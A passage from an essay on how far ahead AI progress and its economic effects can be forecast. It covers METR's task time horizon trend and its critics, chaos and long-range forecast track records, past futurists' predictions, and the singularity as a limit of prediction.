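The 48% success rate is hard to interpret because the report gave no probabilities and its authors graded their own predictions. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-ten chance of coming true, but poor if each was nearly certain. The misses are more informative. The authors conclude that they were more often wrong about timing than about direction. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States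 and China. They counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Counting partial hits as half, they scored 75% on what companies would do with AI and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, although the last two categories contain only four predictions each.

### The task time horizon and its trend break

METR's task time horizon covers models going back to 2019, which gives forecasters a longer series than most benchmarks do. To estimate the horizon, METR usually pays skilled people to do each task, runs an AI system on the same tasks several times, and finds the task length at which a curve fitted to the results crosses a 50% success rate.

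In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested many of the models. The table shows the doubling times in days.

| Models included | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
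| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run growth rate stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. More recent growth was much faster on both sets of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) used new, harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time.

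People were slow to recognize this trend break. METR's original paper had mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported the idea. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by then, but METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time was a little over two hours. METR's January revision raised that estimate by 55%, so the limits of the older tasks had hidden part of the acceleration.

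*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested statistically for a break in the trend of AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It then compared the curves by hindcasting, which means fitting them to earlier data and checking how well they predict later results, mainly up to six months ahead. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it closely fits the data used to draw it.

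Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated: the task time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a broader index of AI capabilities. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. The line for reasoning models began higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not how fast it was going.

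The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not accelerate there because companies have not trained their models for such conditions, but adds that the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, whose answers a computer can check automatically. This makes it much easier to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

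A trend break causes much larger errors in forecasts of this measure than in forecasts of solar panel prices. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true one is 3.6, the actual horizon will be about three times the forecast after one year. It will be about nine times the forecast after two years and nearly 30 times after three. A forecaster who missed the break entirely could therefore still get the order of magnitude right one year ahead, but not three years ahead.

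Knowing that progress has sped up does not show how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after METR's January revision, predicted that it would be temporary because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November suggests that little of this slowdown had happened by then.

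Cotra revised her forecast in the opposite direction. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. A month later METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous leader's roughly five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. But the highest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured among public models in November was 27 hours. Their tasks differed from the earlier ones, and the year was not quite over, but her original forecast looks more accurate than the revised one.

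The February measurement was uncertain, which helps explain Cotra's overcorrection. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few long ones remained to test it. Cotra knew this and said she did not take the figure literally. But a single noisy result soon after a trend break can look like the start of another.

### Criticism of the measure

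Critics have questioned whether the task time horizon measures anything useful. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional networks. METR offered these testers bonuses for speed but also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. When METR compared testers like these with its own engineers on problems from its own software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. If an AI completes a "five-hour" task that an experienced employee would finish in one hour, the measure exaggerates how much of that employee's work the AI could take over.

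METR usually replies that such errors affect the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon will be too, and the doubling time will stay the same. Witkin objects that the errors may not be uniform. Expertise might save more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case progress towards long tasks has been slower than it appears.

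*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), largely supports METR on this point. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might be distorted as well.

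*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives another reason to trust the growth rate of time horizons more than their level. It used a language model to estimate how long tasks would take humans, and found that horizons on WeirdML doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML, about three times METR's figure for the same model. A statement that AI "can do 12-hour tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of task.

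Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. The scale can't explain the later growth, when METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, in a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

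The more serious problem for predicting changes in people's jobs is the gap between test tasks and ordinary work. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were closer to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. It also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Everyday use is not a controlled test, since employees can change what they ask AI to do, but the comparison suggests that AI's performance on real work can lag well behind its performance on a benchmark even when the benchmark's trend is genuine.

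### What forecasters foresaw

The direction of progress was easy to predict because the best score on a fixed test can only rise or stay level. Forecasters deserve more credit for predicting the size of the changes over one year. The median revenue forecast in the 2025 survey was wrong by a factor of about two, but it was still much more accurate than a forecast of no change. Cotra's January forecast of the task time horizon was even closer.

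Forecasts of how fast AI will progress after a trend breaks have no comparable track record. Experienced forecasters who looked at the same few results in early 2026 disagreed about whether progress would slow or speed up further, and some changed their minds within months.

The order in which AI would gain skills was also hard to foresee. Superforecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, yet by August 2026 it was proving new theorems, though it still could not handle a wedding. METR found a similar contrast in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

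Whether a task has checkable answers is a rough guide to how soon AI may be able to do it. In an accounts office, matching payments to invoices has an answer that a program can check, but persuading a client to explain a missing payment does not. The guide is imperfect, since forecasters underestimated progress in hacking competitions even though these also have checkable answers. It also gives no dates, so a trainee who spends most of her day matching payments can't use it to judge whether that work will last another two years or ten.

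## Why accuracy falls over decades, and what stays predictable

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have been able to check covered one to three years, but a 25-year mortgage that begins in 2026 runs until 2051. According to premise 2, forecasts that far ahead provide little information because errors accumulate. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, errors accumulate because every year brings a new shock. Long-range forecasts are also less accurate because tiny errors can grow exponentially, people have not yet made many of the decisions that will matter, and some events depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.

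### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. After 20 days it will have doubled ten times and be about 1,000 times as large. A forecaster who makes his first measurement a thousand times as accurate therefore gains only about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement gains him another 20. In general, if an error doubles every d days, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size E, the forecast is useful for

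d × log₂(E / e)

days. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the data adds the same fixed amount of time.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, uses a simple equation to show how small measurement errors limit prediction. Each second, a number x changes to x² − 1.9. If x starts at 0.5, its path never repeats. A forecaster who measures the starting value wrongly by one part in ten billion can predict the path for about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as accurate extends this to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that even a machine with vastly more computing power than people might foresee little more than they do. It also points out that x always stays between −2 and 2, which a forecaster can work out from a crude measurement. Knowing the range is enough for many decisions, even when chaos makes the path unpredictable.

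Weather is the best-studied example. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts by almost 17 days. But later research they cite found that the same cut in today's forecasts would extend their useful range outside the tropics and polar regions to only about 15 days in total.

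The gain from better measurements is smaller because the smallest errors grow fastest. An error in the position of one small disturbance quickly spreads to larger disturbances, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined physics-based models in which the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Beyond some point, better measurements therefore barely extend how far ahead we can predict.

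Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what the weather had later done. These forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody can make such adjustments in real time, because they require knowing the weather in advance. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. They cut its error by 86% at ten days, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21% after four days. AI models may also be unsuitable for finding the atmosphere's limit, since Hassanzadeh and his colleagues found that such models lack the butterfly effect.

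That fault seems to help the models forecast, since leaving out detail can sometimes let a forecaster see further ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of one AI model, Pangu-Weather. The version that advances a day at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that advances an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. They attribute the difference to training data that leaves out fast, small-scale changes, which lets a model learn their average effect without picking up their rapidly growing errors.

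It is less clear how far chaos limits forecasts of technology or jobs. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* lists economic and stock market models among chaotic systems, but economists have no equations for a labour market as reliable as those for the atmosphere. Weather forecasts can fail within weeks even though scientists know the underlying laws, but this doesn't show how quickly a forecast about accountants goes wrong.

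### Decisions that nobody has taken yet

Between now and 2051, legislators will decide many times whether a qualified person must sign a company's accounts, and voters will choose those legislators. More accurate measurements today can't show forecasters what these decisions will be, because nobody has made them yet.

People can change their decisions in response to a forecast, and this can make the forecast wrong. If many people believe a forecast that electricians will be scarce in 2035, for example, more may train as electricians and prevent the shortage. Believing a forecast can also help make it true. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that companies and states that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that if it did become inevitable, this race would be a large part of the reason.

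People with stable interests often act predictably. When forecasters cannot predict a decision, they can make the forecast conditional on it. For example, a student can use the forecast "If the law still requires a qualified signature, small firms will still need access to an accountant" without knowing how likely the law is to change. She can check every year whether the law still requires the signature.

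### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no one can predict the future course of history, however good the data. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has two premises:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

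If both premises are true, the course of history is unpredictable too. Popper supports the second premise by arguing that it is logically impossible for people to know today what they will discover only tomorrow. A physicist who had predicted the full content of Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then, 15 years before Einstein published it.

The usual reply is that a forecaster may foresee the timing of a discovery, its limits or its consequences without knowing its content. People who extrapolated the falling cost of transistors did not know how engineers would keep making them smaller. In 1964, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books, although he could not have designed such a telephone. Limits are even easier to foresee, since no discovery will produce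 an engine that creates energy from nothing. Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain social developments will follow under certain conditions.

This reply works best for discoveries that continue a measured trend or meet an obvious need. It does not help with discoveries nobody has imagined, because forecasters cannot date something they can't even roughly describe. Popper's first premise is also a matter of degree. New knowledge may transform accounting by 2040, but whether a particular borrower can pay her instalments that year will also depend on her health, her savings and the interest rate.

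### A test over 25 years

All three reasons make it plausible that accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead, but none shows how fast. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measured the rate using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups, 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, estimated the probability that various countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that various national borders would change.

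The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared people with a rule that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change occurred. The rule had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share beforehand.

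| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: rule | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters made larger errors the further ahead they predicted on both subjects, and their errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of this growth is unrelated to skill, because few borders change within five years, so even a crude rule scores well, while over 25 years there are more changes to miss. Comparing forecasters with the rule is therefore more informative. On borders, their errors were about a third smaller than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth smaller at 25. The nuclear experts' errors were still about half the rule's at 25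 years.

On average, those experts gave a probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why countries break up. Building a bomb is also a political decision, and some experts foresaw those decisions too. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

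The study is small and deliberately covers slow-moving subjects, to give forecasters a chance. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear experts, and India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear success. Most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, using a scale that forced them to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events. The results refute the claim that nobody can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, but they are a poor guide to how well people would forecast a fast-moving subject such as AI.

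The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear experts gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. For the next hundred years, the averages were 40% and 42%. Whatever the experts knew that lowered their ten-year estimate hardly affected their hundred-year estimate. Their good record on this question doesn't prove much, because they would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

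### The record of past futurists

Many older technology forecasts exist, but few are useful as evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past exercises that forecast at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources researchers found had no figures for 2000, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

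Most of the exercises also gave no probabilities and had no baseline for comparison, and many forecasters had little reason to be careful because nobody planned to check their work. Muehlhauser notes that people on both sides of the argument therefore tend to rely on anecdotes. The familiar stories of both absurd and prophetic predictions are weak evidence.

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate these forecasts, and the panel judged about 45% of them accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human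 hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they probably accepted some 90% to 95% of the list, which Muehlhauser reads as an expectation that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would come true. Their wording is ambiguous, but he also points out that the book gives 25 "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83%, so the 100 on the main list must have seemed more likely than that. Under the Metaculus scoring rule, a forecaster who gave each of the 100 a 90% chance would have lost about 90 points per question on average and done far worse than one who answered 50% every time.

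Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reads the same result more favourably. He judges the quality of predictions separately from how confident people were in them. He argues that if nearly half of a list of bold ideas comes true over 33 years, the list was informative, even though the people who made it were far too sure of it.

He also commissioned a study of three science fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, which avoids selecting people because their predictions came true. The researchers collected predictions from their non-fiction and scored those that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out predictions the researchers found ambiguous. The last column, calculated from Karnofsky's figures, covers predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

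| Writer | All predictions correct | About technology alone | About its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He acknowledges that there is no benchmark for a good hit rate, since anyone can raise theirs by predicting the obvious, and he asks readers to judge the predictions' difficulty from the examples. Heinlein correctly predicted, for example, that nobody would invent time travel. He was right on one of the 17 predictions that the researchers rated as difficult.

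Critics have disputed the scoring. The researchers marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years, though the first person went into space in 1961. A reader objected to this in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay. Vice, by contrast, had called Asimov's 1964 forecast for 2014 "wildly off" as a whole and accused other outlets of praising only the details that came true. Counting ambiguous cases as failures also lowers Asimov's success rate from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. These percentages are therefore too uncertain to show whether futurists in general are good or bad at prediction.

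All three writers predicted what machines would be able to do more accurately than they predicted the consequences, which matter most to someone choosing an occupation. This difference between the table's last two columns is harder to dismiss, because the same judges scored both. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading instead of a systematic count, similarly finds that futurists were fairly accurate about what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the long-term social consequences.

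In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one set of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the 2009 predictions were true as false, but that false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The 2019 predictions may also have been bolder, so the longer time span may not explain the whole decline in accuracy.

### Exceptions to the rule

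The near future tends to be easier to predict than the distant future, but there are many exceptions. People in Stockholm can't tell whether it will rain 20 days from now, but they can be confident that next July will be warmer than next January. Likewise, the price of solar panels is more likely to fall over the next ten years than over the next year.

Some quantities, such as population, change slowly because of what they consist of. The people who will be 44 in 2051 are 19 now, so a forecaster can estimate their number from today's population, expected deaths and migration. Muehlhauser's list of precise forecasts includes one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The true figure was a little under 6.2 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high, whereas a forecast of no change would have been a third too low. Asimov's 1964 forecast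 for 2014, which Vice otherwise dismissed, put the population at 6.5 billion. The true figure was about 7.3 billion, so his forecast was 11% too low. The 19-year-old can therefore know roughly how many people her age will be looking for work in 2051, though not what work there will be.

Physical limits hold however far ahead we look. A signal travelling the roughly 17,000 kilometres over the earth's surface from London to Sydney will take at least 57 milliseconds in 2051, as it does now, because nothing travels faster than light. But people often mistake the end of a trend for a physical limit. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis had offered his figure only as an illustration.

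People can also be much surer that something will happen than when it will happen. Suppose a worker has an 8% chance of losing her job in any given year, independently of other years. Her chance of losing a job at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.92²⁵, or about 88%. She can be fairly sure that she will lose a job before she pays off a 25-year mortgage, although she probably won't lose one in any particular year. People tend to underestimate how such risks add up. When Tetlock's forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, their figures for 10 and 25 years were mostly lower than this calculation implies.

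Writers on AI make a similar claim without a similar basis. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that a singularity would happen than about how it would happen. The worker's 88% comes from a yearly rate that she could estimate from other people's experience. Nobody can estimate a rate that way for a singularity, because one has never happened. Waiting also can't prove the prediction wrong unless someone sets a date.

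### What history can settle about AI

Arguments about AI's long-run effects depend more on how people interpret the history of technology than on measurements of AI. Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from a looser group of sceptics. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will keep growing exponentially, hold steady or stagnate.

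Kurzweil and Modis predict different futures from the same history, using data that Modis gathered. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he believes new technologies will keep replacing old ones, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long progress will take to level off.

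Forecasters cannot tell from early data whether growth will stay exponential or level off in an S-curve. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is only 5%, much less than the typical error in a one-year forecast of solar panel prices. By the time the gap is obvious, much of the growth is over. A forecaster who expects a ceiling needs some other basis for estimating where it is, such as a physical limit or a shortage of money or electricity.

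The idea that progress is exponential is also much older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a general law of acceleration in 1904, starting from the growth of coal output. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Sceptics have their own historical evidence, including an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would mean that each new advance takes more research effort than the last. Each side extends a different past trend, and neither can show from the historical record alone that its trend will continue.

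Fisher and Severini conclude that such questions may never be fully answerable. This seems right for predictions about the whole course of technology but too pessimistic for shorter-term ones, since researchers can test each year whether AI progress is speeding up. The economist Daron Acemoglu cautiously limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. Ten years covers a four-year degree and the first six years of a career, but less than half of a 25-year mortgage.

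## The singularity as a limit of prediction

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied lost accuracy gradually over 25 years. Some writers on AI instead expect foresight to end abruptly at a singularity, when minds more intelligent than any human start shaping events. They think nobody can predict what a mind more intelligent than their own will do.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress. By Ulam's account, this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as we know it. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

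In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

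Vinge came to the subject through fiction. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and he planned a sequel about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. He never wrote the sequel, and when he tried something similar, the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can call a character a genius, but he can't describe her best plan unless he can think of it himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, includes Vinge's account of the rejection.

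*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied the same difficulty to forecasting. Vinge wrote that science fiction authors who tried to work out in detail what technology might do were increasingly aware of "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in networks of computers and their users, in people closely linked to computers, or through biological improvement of the brain.

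Extrapolating from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that range ends in four years.

The date of the singularity depended heavily on how much computing power a brain has, which nobody knew. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap would take about 20 years, until 2012, and closing the larger one about 66 years, until 2058. Most participants accepted an estimate of 10 to 40 years. Even with powerful enough hardware, Vinge expected many false starts in writing the software.

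### What people mean by the word

"Singularity" is a metaphor from mathematics and physics. In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, even if nothing becomes infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x, for example, falls in a straight line to zero and then rises in another. Someone who had seen only the falling half would wrongly expect it to continue below zero.

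The comparison with physics likens the limit of prediction to the event horizon of a black hole. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, describes how a collapsing star can become a black hole, whose gravity is so strong that not even light escapes. Outsiders can see nothing beyond the event horizon. The comparison is imperfect because people who live until 2051 will see what that year is like, but an outsider can never see into a black hole, however long they wait.

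Writers have since used the word for several different ideas. Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies, distinguished three versions. In a "transcension", people or their successors become something entirely different. An "inflexion point" is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow. A "wall", or prediction horizon, is a date after which we can't predict or understand much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the claims that progress becomes almost vertical, that someone creates superintelligence, and that nobody can know what follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described three schools of thought. The three writers' categories match only roughly.

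| Idea | Sandberg | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes very fast | – | Verticality | Accelerating change |
| Superhuman minds transform the world | Transcension | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion |
| Foresight fails | Wall | Unpredictability | Event horizon |
| Progress peaks and then slows | Inflexion point | – | – |

Only the third row is about a limit of prediction, and it doesn't follow from the others. Bostrom asked what we should say if superintelligence arrived amid very rapid progress but people had correctly foreseen the results. We might say that no singularity had occurred, or that one had occurred and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a question about words, but thought people should settle it before arguing.

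Yudkowsky gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Strong believers in accelerating change think technology follows such smooth curves that they can predict when new technologies will arrive, including human-level AI. Strong believers in an event horizon think the future after superhuman intelligence is completely unpredictable. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe life in 2099 therefore contradicts the event horizon school. That also contradicts those who expect an intelligence explosion, since they think progress would stop following the old curve once machines did the research.

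Vinge avoided this contradiction by extrapolating only as far as the event, but his position requires different standards before and after it. He trusted a hardware trend for up to 37 years, from 1993 to 2030, but trusted no extrapolation beyond the singularity.

The ambiguity of the word "singularity" still causes confusion. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but also described the change as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. His description is closest to the sense of accelerating change. Someone could agree with all of it and still think that careful forecasters can predict a good deal about 2030.

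### The argument for a wall

The case for an event horizon has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds more intelligent than any human will come to shape events.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be able to think as well as it does.
3. No human can think as well as those minds.
4. Therefore no human can predict events after they appear.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves, so they would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

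Yampolskiy's proof supports a narrower conclusion than the argument for a limit on prediction needs. He concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a more intelligent system, even if its goals are known, but adds that statistical predictions may still do better than chance. Most useful forecasts are statistical in this way. For example, a borrower does not need to predict everyone's decisions to estimate whether she is likely to have an income.

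The proof also assumes that the person works without help. Someone who has never played chess could predict a chess program's every move by running an exact copy of it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, therefore limits the claim to predictions made without machine aid. This exception helps little with long-range forecasting, because nobody can run a copy of a system that does not exist yet.

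How well people could predict a superhuman mind also depends on how it is superior. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. If a humanlike mind ran a million times as fast as ours, a person could in principle follow its reasoning, but would need almost two years to retrace one minute of it, far too long to predict its decisions. With strong superhumanity, more time might not help. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

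### What a chess spectator can predict

Chess offers a test of the premise that predicting a mind requires thinking as well as it does. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves, since they could then have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it could.

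A spectator who does not know how a knight moves can still forecast the result of a chess match by looking up the players' ratings. Chess organizations base these ratings on past results, and under the usual formula a player rated 400 points above his opponent can expect to score about 91% of the possible points over many games. Predicting the moves is much harder. If a spectator who knows the game a little guesses 30% of the stronger player's moves correctly, his chance of guessing 40 in a row is less than one in a hundred billion billion.

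LessWrong uses an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to show that a spectator can know something about the result of a chess game that his forecasts of the moves don't capture. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. If he has no idea, he can give each of 20 legal moves 5%, which is a well-calibrated but imprecise forecast. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. In any position, he therefore assigns the same probabilities to either player's next move, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

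He also draws different conclusions from a surprising move depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that it is probably better than he realized, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, he concludes that it is probably a blunder.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict that it will end up at the airport. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. He doesn't need a map, or even to know where in the city they started.

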